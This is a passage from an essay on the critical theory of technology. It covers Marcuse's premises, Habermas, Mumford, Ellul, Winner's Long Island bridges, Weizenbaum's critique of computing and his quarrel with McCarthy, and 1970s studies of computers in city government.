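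Many readers have taken the book for an attack on reason. *Redeeming Reason* (1998) defends the book by citing its stated aim of preparing "a positive conception of enlightenment." That was certainly the aim, but the book describes the trap in far more detail than the way out.

### Marcuse's four steps

Herbert Marcuse, a colleague from the institute who stayed in the United States after the war, turned this criticism on the prosperous societies of his own day. They kept order, argued Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, with technology and a rising standard of living where earlier rulers had needed terror. His argument has four premises:

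1. People who design a technology make social choices.
2. Those choices serve the groups that already rule.
3. The technology is efficient, so the choices look like neutral technical necessities.
4. Anyone who opposes them therefore appears to be opposing reason.

An assembly line is a good example to test them on. Suppose forty workers build washing machines at benches, in ten teams of four. Each team finishes six machines a day and decides for itself who does what. The owner then replaces the benches with a moving line of forty stations, where each worker repeats one task. The line finishes a machine every six minutes, or 80 in an eight-hour day, up from 60. The manager can raise that to 96 by speeding up the line to one machine every five minutes. A worker who complains is told that the same forty people are making a third more machines, and that wages have gone up.

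The first premise is right about the assembly line. Its designer could have left room for stock to pile up between stations, so that people could work at different speeds, or put the speed control on the factory floor. But Marcuse also made a much broader claim. In his chapter on science, he argued that modern physics, by treating nature as measurable stuff with no purposes of its own, was suited in advance to controlling things, and that the control of people came with it. He wrote that scientists in a pacified world would "establish essentially different facts." He gave no example of such a fact, and the motor that drives the line obeys the same physical laws whoever sets its speed. He granted that modern science had far greater objective validity than anything before it. When he noticed that he seemed to be calling for a physics of purposes, he denied it without giving an argument.

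The second premise is harder to judge. Marcuse wrote that the original choice among technologies comes from "the play of the dominant interests." The owner of the washing machine factory may have wanted more control over his workers, or he may have been trying to keep up with a competitor. Marcuse himself noticed that technology was making capitalist and communist societies more alike. This could be because assembly lines suit any ruling group, or merely because they are useful for producing goods in large quantities. To tell these explanations apart, one would need a case in which an owner accepted worse production in return for more control.

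The line produces a third more per paid hour, but it may be less efficient if we also count sore wrists and the cost of replacing people who quit. "Efficient" always means efficient at turning some counted cost into some counted benefit, so whoever chooses what to count can hide a lot. Yet a motor that uses less electricity for the same wash is an improvement for owner, worker and customer. Marcuse had no method for telling gains like the motor's from those that depend on leaving costs out.

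The fourth premise concerns what people think and want. Marcuse wrote that refusing to go along had come to seem "neurotic and impotent." When a worker and his boss enjoyed the same television program, Marcuse took it as a sign that workers had adopted the needs that kept the system running, and he called most of these needs false. He held that only individuals themselves could decide which needs were false, and only once they were free. This makes the claim very hard to refute, since by his account people who say they are content are not yet free to judge.

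Marcuse acknowledged this weakness in his introduction, where he warned that he would waver between two contradictory hypotheses, one that advanced societies could contain any real change and the other that forces existed which might break them open. The civil rights and student protests of the same decade therefore count neither for nor against his argument. He called his claims hypotheses and rarely gave references. Perhaps the most telling evidence, he suggested, would come from watching television or listening to AM radio for an hour a day over a couple of days, commercials included.

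One version of the fourth premise is testable. A worker on an assembly line can fill in a form to report that a wrench is the wrong size, but there may be no form for asking why the office sets the line's speed. That kind of objection sounds unreasonable partly because nobody has the job of answering it.

Marcuse never settled who was in charge. He wrote of "the masters of the apparatus" and of interests hidden behind it, which describes power danger. In the same chapter he wrote that total administration "absorbs even the administrators," which describes systemic domination. Both can be true of the factory. The manager gains from a faster line, but if he slowed it down the owner would replace him, and if the owner slowed it down the bank might call in the owner's loan. Marcuse did not want people to give up machinery. He called the power of the machine "the stored-up and projected power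 of man" and thought that mechanized work could become the basis of a new freedom.

### Habermas's objection and Feenberg's reply

Jürgen Habermas, a younger Frankfurt philosopher, answered Marcuse in the 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'." He separated work from interaction. In work, people follow technical rules, which prove bad when they fail in practice. In interaction, people coordinate through language and shared norms, which need the agreement of those who live under them. Every society has to work to survive, and tools have taken over the functions of the hand, then of the senses and the brain, so Habermas could not see what other kind of technology a freer society might have. According to *The Problem of Technics in Habermas*, Marcuse tied technology to a particular class at a particular time, while Habermas tied it to the human species.

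Habermas was also worried, but about technical reasoning being applied where it doesn't belong. A government that sees its only job as keeping the economy running will treat questions about how people ought to live as problems for experts. In the factory, someone has to coordinate workers, parts and time, whoever owns it, but the people concerned should discuss how fast a person should have to work. On Habermas's account, the harm comes when the manager treats that question as a technical one and uses a production chart to answer it.

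This argument refutes Marcuse's alternative physics, but it is much weaker against the modest form of his first premise. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, has replied on Marcuse's behalf that technical action in general may belong to every society, but people always install a particular technology. The owner installs a line with the speed control in the office, and that design already favors somebody. If the line runs only at five minutes, the workers' free discussion about the right speed will make no difference.

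Feenberg defends Marcuse only in part. In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, he identifies a "romantic" strand in Marcuse's theory, which holds that technical reason cannot serve a free society until it changes fundamentally, and he doubts that Marcuse ever reconciled it with the rest. Others have wanted to keep that strand. The sociologist Ben Agger argued in 1976 that by rejecting a new science, Habermas had left himself with mere political reform, but this objection concerns the consequences of Habermas's position and gives no reason to think a new science is possible. Iijima (2025), in *Habermas' Critique of Marcuse and the Communicative Turn*, sees less conflict between Habermas and Marcuse and reads Habermas's criticism as an attempt to rescue Marcuse's theory.

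### Mumford and Ellul

Two critics outside the Frankfurt School wrote about the technological system as a whole. Lewis Mumford, an American writer on cities and technology, published "Authoritarian and Democratic Technics" in 1964. He argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the end of the Stone Age. Authoritarian technics, centered on a system, is immensely powerful but unstable, while democratic technics, centered on people, is weaker but resourceful and durable. A pyramid built by conscripted labor gangs would belong to the first kind and a village workshop to the second.

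The great weakness of the old authoritarian systems was their dependence on people who could disobey. Mumford thought that automation had finally removed this weakness. As Hong describes the theory, the more a technology centers on its own system, the less anyone can control it, including the managers at the top. Mumford called the combination of technical and bureaucratic machinery the "megamachine." His remedy was to cut the system back until people could intervene in it again. He liked the story of the astronaut John Glenn, who insisted on steering his spacecraft by hand when the automatic control began to fail. The story supports him on one point, since Glenn needed a craft that a person could still fly. Mumford's other example was the 1965 power failure, when New Yorkers supposedly felt more alive than ever. But a magazine report of people's mood during one blackout is weak evidence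 of how they would live without the grid.

Mumford had been far more hopeful in 1934, when he urged people to learn objectivity and neutrality from the machine. Hong attributes the change to what Mumford had since seen of automation and cybernetics. Mumford's training and earlier career explain his change of view no better than Wiener's explained his.

Jacques Ellul published *The Technological Society* in French in 1954. By "technique" he meant all efficient methods, including bookkeeping, propaganda and police work as well as machines. Such methods spread because anyone who refuses them falls behind. If one hospital adopts a scheduling system that sees more patients per hour, its insurer begins to expect that rate, and soon every hospital nearby has to follow, even those whose doctors think the visits are too short. Ellul concluded that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical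 autonomy."

His word "autonomy" can mislead readers from AI safety. An autonomy danger comes from a particular machine whose purpose has gone wrong, and none of the hospitals in the example has such a machine. The example isn't a power danger either, because no one ordered the shorter visits and the insurer is only matching other insurers. Mumford's megamachine and Ellul's technique are both forms of systemic domination.

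One of the two theories could be wrong and the other right. Mumford thought that people could choose democratic technology over authoritarian technology, although many systems have features of both. Chile's Cybersyn, for example, was supposed to send its data to a central computer but leave most decisions in the factories. Ellul left much less room for choice, because he thought that efficiency determines which methods are adopted. Cases where powerful people choose a less efficient method and suffer no consequences count against his theory.

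### The bridges of Long Island

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner turned to particular cases, beginning with the bridges over Long Island's parkways, some of which leave only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and parks for decades, had about two hundred of these bridges built low to keep out twelve-foot-tall buses. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly traveled by bus, would then have trouble reaching Jones Beach, the park Moses was proudest of. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. It is a strong example because the bridges kept Moses's prejudice in effect without any guard or written rule, and hardly anyone noticed.

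The bridge story became one of the best known in the study of technology. In *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, the German sociologist Joerges (1999) found that it rested on two interviews Caro had conducted. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, said he had guessed the motive when he stopped his car and measured a bridge. Caro heard this almost half a century after Moses began the parkways. Joerges also found that American parkways excluded buses and trucks anyway, under a rule that dated from horse-drawn wagons, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. People could reach the Long Island beaches by other roads, and raising the bridges would have been expensive.

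Joerges did not have the last word. The Cornell historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on three slightly older parkways north of the city. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, reproduces his figures:

| Parkway | Average clearance |
|---|---|
| Southern State (eastbound) | 2.73 m |
| Bronx River | 2.94 m |
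| Hutchinson River | 3.08 m |
| Saw Mill River | 3.13 m |

Moses's bridges really were lower, and Campanella concluded that Shapiro had probably told the truth. But he agreed with Joerges about the ban on buses. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes Campanella as writing that all the early parkways banned buses for reasons that had nothing to do with race.

The measurements are better evidence of what Moses intended than of what the bridges did. Winner's twelve-foot bus is 3.66 meters tall, so on these averages it would not have fitted under the older bridges either, unless it kept to the middle of the arch. Buses also reached the beach. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a 1937 timetable with several daily services from Flushing to Jones Beach. Caro had not denied this. He complained that buses had to take slow local roads, and that Black groups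 found it hard to get the permits that chartered buses needed to enter the park. Discrimination through permits is ordinary and does not depend on the height of a bridge.

In *Path Dependence*, Ein Habar (2023) quotes Shapiro on why Moses would bother with low bridges if buses were already illegal. Shapiro said Moses knew a later government could change the law but "You can't change a bridge after it's up." This explanation is plausible, and it would make the bridges a safeguard against a change in the law, but the rest of the story also comes from Shapiro.

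In *The whale and the reactor*, Winner (2020) stood by the example of Moses's bridges, but he now placed them on the Long Island Expressway instead of the parkways. He credited the story to Koppelman, whom he called an associate of Moses. Joerges had compared the spread of the story to the children's game of telephone, and Winner himself seems to have changed it in the retelling.

### What survives without the bridges

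Winner added that readers can look for political artifacts elsewhere, whatever they think of the bridges. His original essay already contained better examples. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on pneumatic molding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. Unskilled workers could run them, and McCormick was fighting a union of skilled molders. Citing the historian Robert Ozanne, Winner reports that the machines made worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick dropped them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

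McCormick accepted worse production in return for more control, which is the kind of evidence Marcuse's second premise lacked. The case is a problem for Ellul, because McCormick did not choose the machines for their efficiency. It doesn't support Marcuse's third premise, because McCormick got his way without appealing to efficiency. One factory also doesn't show how common such choices are.

In other examples, no one planned the outcome. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass, and plant breeders supplied tomatoes tough enough to withstand it. The machine saved growers five to seven dollars a ton, but each one cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the end of the 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000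 jobs. Two scholars who studied the case concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. When farmworkers' lawyers sued, the university replied that accepting their complaint would mean giving up all research with a practical use. This reply is an example of Marcuse's fourth premise, because it treated people who asked whom the research served as enemies of research.

Winner also considered a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular kind of authority regardless of who owns them. The atom bomb is his clearest case, because any state that keeps one needs a strict chain of command. He left the question open for railroads and refineries. Large systems have usually been centrally managed, but Swedish car plants had tried self-directed assembly teams, and he thought the evidence could not show whether hierarchy was necessary or just customary. The same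 question applies to the washing machine factory, where somebody must make sure that the drums arrive before the doors, but it doesn't follow that the same person must set the speed.

Joerges drew a more radical lesson from the bridges, arguing that the power of built things comes from the rights people attach to them, such as who owns a road and who may use it, and only rarely from their shape. This fits the parkways well but not another of Winner's examples, the steps in front of public buildings. Architects built such steps for generations without meaning to exclude anyone, yet they stop a person in a wheelchair even if the law gives her every right to enter. Rights become relevant later, when disabled people organize and a court orders a ramp.

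The first of Marcuse's premises therefore holds in its modest form, and it never depended on the example of Robert Moses. Designers settle questions about who gets what, sometimes without noticing. Historians have to find out case by case whether those decisions favor existing rulers.

### How much of this was about computers

At first, very little of this work was about computers. When Horkheimer defined instrumental reason in 1947, he compared thinking with an industrial process and did not refer to computers. Marcuse did mention them in his chapter on science, writing that an electronic computer "can serve equally a capitalist or socialist administration," just as a cyclotron can serve a war party or a peace party. He presented this as an argument that a defender of neutral technology might make, and replied that technology is no longer neutral once it becomes the universal form of production.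 His reply applies to steam presses as much as to computers. Mumford was more direct. He called the inventors of computers and nuclear bombs the pyramid builders of the age, and he counted "cybernetic direction" among the things that had freed authoritarian systems from disobedient people. In 1980 Winner mentioned computers mostly in passing, for example when he noted that an office that has decided to buy them can still fight over who gets access. His remarks on algorithms and artificial intelligence date from 2020.

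Later readers connected critical theory more closely to computing. Joseph Weizenbaum drew on both Horkheimer and Mumford in *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In *Wisdom and Machines*, a review of that book, Angus (1979) called the computer a physical embodiment of instrumental reason. He argued that you can add apples and oranges only if you first agree to count both as pieces of fruit, and that arithmetic can't determine whether color and taste matter for the purpose at hand. Similarly, a program applies its rules to whatever data it receives, after someone has decided what the data will leave out. Angus was describing the programs of the 1970s. Systems trained on vast amounts of human writing pick up a good deal of the context those programs lacked, although people still decide what to train them for.

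## Weizenbaum and the critics of computerization in the 1970s

Unlike the critical theorists, Joseph Weizenbaum had built the kind of machines he wrote about. A computer scientist at MIT, he had helped design a check-processing system for the Bank of America, and in the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed statements back into questions. He had read Horkheimer, Ellul and Mumford, and he knew how programmers worked. He thought some of the most important programs had become too complicated for anyone to explain.

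### Who asks the questions

Weizenbaum opened *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), an article in *Science*, with a parody of the usual essay on the subject. Such an essay praises the computer, admits some worries about privacy and jobs, offers technical remedies for both, and ends by asking for more research money. He thought computers had so far changed society much less than the press supposed, and that their larger effects would be indirect, like those of the microscope. The microscope showed people microorganisms, which made the germ theory of disease possible. That theory weakened the belief that God sends illness as a punishment, an effect nobody in the seventeenth century could have foreseen.

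The indirect effect of computers that most worried Weizenbaum was on the questions people ask. People correctly saw that large data banks threatened them. A "simple man," he wrote, might ask whether anyone needed the data banks, but the public debate went straight to the electronics that would make them safe. Weizenbaum concluded that people had "abdicated to technology the very duty to formulate questions."

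This can't be literally true, because a person has to raise the question of safeguards. He gave a more convincing account thirteen years later in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview with MIT's student newspaper. He said that people from medicine, law and education come to MIT because they have heard that computers solve many problems, and ask which of theirs a computer would solve. He called the computer "a solution looking for a problem." Even if computers in classrooms raised reading scores, he thought someone should still ask why Johnny can't read. Johnny may be coming to school hungry because the breakfast program has ended. Buying computers lets a school board show that it is doing something without anyone having to talk about poverty.

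The board could fairly answer that it has no power to end poverty but does have money for computers, and that Johnny is better off if he learns to read. Weizenbaum's argument is strongest where the computer takes money or attention away from the other question, but he didn't show how often that happens.

### Programs nobody understands

His other worry in 1972 came from the way people write large programs. Some programs rest on an explicit theory. Dendral, he wrote, contained more knowledge of chemistry than many chemists with doctorates have, and Mathlab did the same for applied mathematics. A user who disputes a result from Mathlab, and has ruled out a programming error, can look up the mathematics in dispute. Governments and armies often relied instead on what Weizenbaum called "enormous patchworks of programming techniques." He mentioned the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected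 targets in Vietnam. Teams wrote such systems over many years, and by the time anyone used them, most of the original programmers had moved on.

Suppose a county uses a program to value houses for property tax. The first programmer multiplies each house's floor area by a price for its district. Two years later, a second programmer lowers the price for streets that flood. This cuts the county's revenue, so a third adds a correction that raises every other valuation enough to restore the total. All three then leave. A woman who lives on a hill asks why her bill has gone up by a fifth. The clerk can't tell her, because her street doesn't appear anywhere in the program. He also can't remove the correction without changing 60,000 other bills.

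Weizenbaum argued that in cases like this, people make decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly, and the rules become immune to change because anyone who alters a program without understanding it is likely to break it. He quoted Wiener's 1960 warning that criticism of a machine may come too late to be of use. But Wiener was thinking mainly of machines that act faster than people can follow, whereas the county could run its program once a year. People fail to correct the program because it is large, its authors have left, and the county depends on it. The case is closest to systemic domination, but it also has something in common with autonomy danger, since nobody wanted the woman's bill to rise.

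Weizenbaum thought responsibility for such decisions "has altogether evaporated." When his father ended an argument by saying "it is written," Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author and disagree. He could not do this with the Pentagon's systems, because they had "in a very real sense no authors."

This goes too far. Somebody at the county bought the program, somebody approved the correction, and the tax assessor could suspend the bills tomorrow. An official who says that nobody is responsible is often trying to avoid blame, and Weizenbaum risked giving him an excuse. Weizenbaum probably meant that people had stopped accepting responsibility, since he ended the article by telling computer scientists that each of them "can and must decide" what to work on. He called it "thoroughly immoral" to justify doing the work by reasoning that someone else would do it anyway.

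Weizenbaum had little evidence about the military systems he described, and he cited no study of them. The one disaster he documented was a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons at once in September 1971, but that was an ordinary mistake that people could find and explain. The operating systems of large computers were a better example. He reported that nobody liked some of them, but too many people depended on them for anyone to change them much.

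### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. That April, the magazine *Computers and People* (1976) reprinted part of the preface, in which he reduced the book to two arguments: people differ from machines, and computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can.

Both came partly from the way people had reacted to ELIZA. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* retells how Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some of his colleagues looked forward to cheap automated therapy for everyone, though he had thought of the program as a parody.

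*The Limits of Computation*, a study of ELIZA and its author, quotes a distinction central to Weizenbaum's book. Instrumental reason can make decisions, he wrote, "but there is all the difference between deciding and choosing." Suppose a hospital has one available dialysis machine and two patients who need it. A program scores them on age, chance of survival and number of dependents, and assigns the machine to the first patient, who scores 71 to the second's 68. The program has made a decision. A committee might make the same one, but its members have chosen only if they considered whether age should count at all and are prepared to defend their answer to the second patient's family.

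Weizenbaum drew a similar distinction between judgment and calculation, following the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. She had written that the officials who made policy during the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated." The hospital's program calculates correctly from its weights, but somebody had to judge what those weights should be, and people can easily forget this once the program is running.

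Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might be correct. He objected that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept." He thought a computer's intelligence must remain alien in some human affairs because it doesn't learn about the world as a person does, starting in childhood. Since his argument already allowed for more capable machines, the fact that modern chatbots can do far more than ELIZA doesn't refute it.

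Another weakness of the argument is that human judges also decide on bases that nobody should accept, such as dislike of a defendant's accent. If a program sentenced people more evenly, some defendants might reasonably prefer it, even if its reasons were alien to them. Weizenbaum would have had to explain why an unacceptable human reason is better than an unfamiliar mechanical one. His best answer is probably that a defendant can accuse a judge of prejudice and appeal, but this depends on how courts and programs work in practice, since a court could also allow appeals against a program.

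Sarasin (2022) objects that ELIZA proves the opposite of what Weizenbaum's book claims. In Sarasin's view, the program understood nothing and everything it achieved came from Weizenbaum's skill, so the power lay with human reason. That is true of ELIZA, but Weizenbaum had already allowed for it in 1972, when he wrote that most of the potential harm came from the properties people attribute to computers. A clerk who believes that a program's judgment is better than their own will follow its output even if the program understands nothing.

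### How the computer saved the banks

Wiener had expected automation to throw society into crisis, but Weizenbaum came to think that computers had done harm by preventing a crisis. His example was ERMA, a General Electric computer system he had worked on. Americans wrote about four billion checks in 1943 and eight billion in 1952, and bankers expected 14 billion by 1960. Clerks could not keep up by hand, so ERMA read account details from magnetic ink on the checks.

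Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron that without the computer, the banks might have had to decentralize or reorganize by region. He called this kind of change a "social invention" and said the computer arrived "just in time" to make it unnecessary. He therefore called the computer "a fundamentally conservative force," one that kept power where it already was or made it more secure. He had made the same argument about American institutions in general in his 1976 book. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, he wrote that "there has been no computer revolution" if people measure a revolution by how deeply it changes society.

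ERMA plausibly relieved the pressure on the banks, but it is much less certain what they would have done without it. They could have hired more clerks, or charged for each check so that people wrote fewer. Even a bank that split into regional offices might have kept the same owners and lending policy. The example therefore shows how a computer can let an institution keep its form, but not that ERMA prevented customers or employees from gaining power. Rescuing an institution isn't always bad, either, since people relied on the banks to clear their paychecks.

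When ben-Aaron asked Weizenbaum whether he had had such concerns while designing the system, he answered, "Not in the slightest." He had enjoyed the hard technical problems too much to worry. He dated his doubts to his first ten years at MIT, the years of the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War. Building computer systems had not been enough to make him, at least, afraid of them.

### The quarrel with McCarthy

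John McCarthy, who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford, wrote a hostile review of the book. Weizenbaum replied to him over the computer network on 16 April 1976. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) answers McCarthy's charges one at a time, in a resentful tone.

McCarthy had repeatedly traced the positions in Weizenbaum's book to the politics of the "new left," the radical movement of the 1960s. Weizenbaum dismissed this as "argument by irrelevant political association" and compared it to the earlier use of "pinko" and "commie." He asked whether McCarthy had a logical calculus that proved every idea of the new left wrong. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy had also warned outsiders that the book grew out of a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT, a charge Weizenbaum called "bizarre and absurd."

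McCarthy was making an early version of the founder claim, but about a critic of computing instead of the field's founders. Weizenbaum's answer is a good one, because a fear can be justified whatever the politics of the person who has it. AI safety researchers can say the same to critics who bring up transhumanism. But the answer doesn't address why someone stresses one danger over another, and there McCarthy had a point. Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron that he could not sit by during the 1960s because he knew how German academics had behaved under Hitler. That is political experience, though, and McCarthy seems to have meant, more crudely, that Weizenbaum was repeating a movement's slogans.

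They also disagreed about what the book said. McCarthy thought one of its main points was that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum replied that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He wrote that the whole book was "an attack on the dogmatic coupling of reason to power." He thought technology enthusiasts could not discuss reason without asking how much it could accomplish, and he offered McCarthy's misreading as an example. "Power" here means the capacity to get results, so Weizenbaum was attacking what Horkheimer called instrumental reason more than any particular ruler.

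On speech recognition, Weizenbaum was concerned with power in the ordinary sense. He had written that the Defense Department saw this research as a step toward an automated battlefield, and he denied having written that the department paid for it in order to listen to telephone calls. But he had added his own opinion that governments would use it for snooping. As evidence he cited a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was already using computers to sort nearly all the cable and telex traffic leaving the United States. He was sure that only technical limits kept the agency from doing the same with telephone calls. That was a guess, but the sorting of cable and telex traffic gave people some reason to wonder about their calls.

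McCarthy saw no objection to a machine practicing psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that the harm a treatment does matters too. He accepted that a surgeon has to think of a patient as an object while cutting. But he feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to see themselves as objects, and he could not call that a cure. He had no results from treated patients to support this prediction. He also did not weigh the risk against the needs of people who cannot get a human therapist.

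### Two calmer reviewers

Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, agreed with more of the book than McCarthy did. In the review he sent McCarthy in March, *Weizenbaum book* (Lederberg, 1976), he accepted that compassion and judgment need the experience of living as a human being, and that people should keep responsibility for moral decisions. But he rejected Weizenbaum's history. Weizenbaum feared that people who see the mind as a machine will feel free to treat one another as machines. Lederberg replied that the most savage tyrannies he could find, including Nazism, had believed that life contained some special force and that their own people had a larger share of it.

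That is a strong objection to the idea that a mechanical view of humanity leads to atrocities. It is weaker against the bomber pilot in Weizenbaum's 1972 article, who does not feel responsible for burned children because he never sees their village, since this can happen whatever the pilot believes about the soul.

Lederberg also doubted that anyone could tell in advance which inventions were dangerous. Speech recognition might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but it might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. He proposed treating each program that was too complex to understand as an experiment, and trusting it only as far as experience allowed. This would work for the county's tax program, because taxpayers would find its errors in their mail, but not for a program that controls nuclear missiles, because there might be no chance to correct its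 first error.

Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on Dendral, did readers a service by stating the argument plainly. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, put it in three steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to cause others to treat people as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot capture all of human experience.
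3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan objected that the first step is hard to apply. An election treats every voter as an anonymous unit, and people want it to. The conclusion also needs the premise that a machine which doesn't fully understand a person must treat that person as less than whole. But a smoke detector understands nothing about the people it protects, and nobody thinks it insults them. Weizenbaum would answer that a smoke detector's job doesn't call for empathy. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument mostly about which jobs do.

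Weizenbaum relied on conscience. He wanted scientists to refuse when an inner voice told them that an act was wrong, and he doubted that they should have to explain why. Buchanan pointed out that other people cannot hear that voice and are no safer for knowing that a scientist has consulted it. The public and its legislators need reasons to make informed decisions about research. Buchanan preferred to build programs that can show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, and to put them in the hands of managers who are able and willing to overrule them.

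This is good advice for the woman on the hill, because if the program could show how it calculated her bill, she would have something to dispute. It protects people less when their landlord or employer owns the program, understands it perfectly and likes what it does.

That autumn Buchanan was collecting the three reviews for a Stanford memo. Weizenbaum (1976) wrote to him that his comments on Lederberg's review no longer applied, because Lederberg seemed to have revised it partly in response to them. His reply to McCarthy could stand, since McCarthy appeared unwilling to change anything. In a note of the same day, *Weizenbaum book reviews*, Lederberg (1976) wrote that he had changed one sentence.

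### Was Weizenbaum alone?

Loeb (2021), in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, examined Weizenbaum's letters to Lewis Mumford, the critic of the "megamachine," and found that Weizenbaum, often described as a lone prophet, had considerable support. Mumford read the whole manuscript and persuaded Weizenbaum that it sometimes matters when a scientist says what humanists have been saying for years. Graduate students in artificial intelligence read a draft and agreed that its subjects belonged on the agenda. After publication, colleagues thanked him for expressing concerns they shared but had never voiced in public.

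ELIZA does not fully explain Weizenbaum's change of heart either. Loeb found that Weizenbaum had warned about the dangers of computers at a symposium in 1965, before he published the program, and had predicted that computer people would one day put out a bulletin with a doomsday clock, as the atomic scientists did.

The letters are one-sided evidence, because Mumford's replies have not survived and colleagues who disliked a book are less likely to approach its author than those who were grateful for it. Weizenbaum also felt alone, however many colleagues agreed with him. In 1978 he told Mumford that the world seemed to be getting worse exponentially, while he could increase his own efforts only linearly.

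Loeb's findings complicate any test of the founder claim. If many computer scientists kept doubts to themselves, a field's publications are an imperfect guide to what its members fear. Weizenbaum had technical training and feared the misuse of computers, which counts against the idea that such training makes people fear only runaway machines. But he reached his position with help from Mumford and Horkheimer, so he and the critical theorists did not arrive at similar conclusions independently.

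### How a policy question becomes a technical one

Abbe Mowshowitz, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, also drew on Horkheimer, quoting him at length near the end of a 1977 lecture. In *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, Mowshowitz (1977) explained more carefully than Weizenbaum had how an organization stops asking about its aims.

Theorists of management, among them Herbert Simon, described a manager's work in three phases: finding a situation that calls for a decision, designing possible solutions, and choosing one. This resembles the work of a scientist, who observes, forms hypotheses and keeps the best. But a scientist ideally seeks the truth, while a manager pursues whatever the organization wants. The comparison lends the authority of science to the manager's methods and draws attention away from the goal. Computers strengthen this effect because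 they can simulate a whole production process and find the best schedule for it once somebody has defined "best".

Mowshowitz's main example was welfare. A government says it wants reform. Its programs are expensive and involve a lot of paperwork, so administrators bring in computers, which are good at tracking transactions. The reform then concentrates on standardizing reports and catching fraud, because fraud is something the system can count, even though nobody has decided that it matters more than helping people out of poverty. Caseworkers have to fill in machine-readable forms, which make heavier caseloads possible. Mowshowitz expected the caseworker to end up as "a data gathering policeman." Once the government has paid for the system, it will not easily give it up, and administrators have good reason to ask for a bigger one.

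He described health care in a similar way. Computer-assisted diagnosis would let a physician manage a team of less qualified staff and process more patients. Preventing illness might do more good, but the medical establishment had made little effort to compare the two.

Mowshowitz was clearer than Weizenbaum about who gains from computerization. In his account, top managers set goals and keep their authority, while middle managers are left with technical duties that a program may eventually take over. He also thought even the highest managers were subject to the ideology of efficiency, so responsibility was "everywhere and nowhere." Like Marcuse, he described both the danger from people who hold power and domination by the system as a whole, but did not quite explain how the two fit together.

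He granted that a good system might save money on paperwork and help people get benefits they were entitled to, but he insisted that the long-term effects would be harmful. His support for this was weak. He wrote that there would be no hard data on caseworkers until it was too late, so critics had to speculate. To show that size had brought no gains in efficiency, he argued that a Ford cost a third of an assembly worker's annual wages in both the 1920s and 1977, and that the cars had not changed appreciably in function, durability or reliability. Most people who had driven both would have disagreed. He also thought that organizations often demand hard data to avoid acting, which is sometimes true, but a critic who says so should be especially careful to get his own facts right.

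### What researchers found in city halls

Rob Kling, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, provided some hard data in a 1978 study of a system for tracking welfare clients in a city he called Riverville. He found that the system did little to make the agencies more efficient. It mainly helped by making them look well run to the federal officials who funded and audited them. This supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that such systems serve administrators before clients. But it doesn't fit his picture of a machine that takes over the work, because much of the benefit in Riverville came from owning the system and showing it to visitors.

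Kling also worked on a much larger project at Irvine with James Danziger, William Dutton and Kenneth Kraemer. Its researchers surveyed computing in the larger American cities and counties by mail, and in 1976 they visited 42 city governments. They interviewed officials and computer staff, collected questionnaires from people who used computing in their work, and judged whether computing had changed anyone's influence. Kraemer and Dutton published an analysis in 1979, and all four wrote up the project in *Computers and Politics* (1982).

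They compared several predictions. Computing might give power to the technical experts who ran it. It might spread influence among many groups, each with its own information. Or it might mostly serve the people who already dominated the government, which they called reinforcement politics. Reinforcement politics fitted best. In many cities they saw no clear shift in influence. Where they saw one, it tended to favor senior executives such as mayors and city managers, and council members seldom gained.

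This can happen without any plot. In a hypothetical city, the city manager wants a monthly report on what each department spends, and a council member wants to compare street repairs in rich and poor neighborhoods. The programming office has time for only one, and its director reports to the city manager. By the next budget hearing, the manager has figures that the council cannot check, and the council member is still relying on complaints from constituents. The software works properly, and the programmers may have no political opinions.

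The result counts against the idea that computers would create a new technical elite. The sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith had both argued that power was moving toward people with technical knowledge, and a city's computer department seemed a likely place to find it. Its staff did have some influence over how things were done, at least because they could say how long a job would take. They had much less influence over what the city did, because a city manager who set their budget and could replace their director did not need to understand the code to control them.

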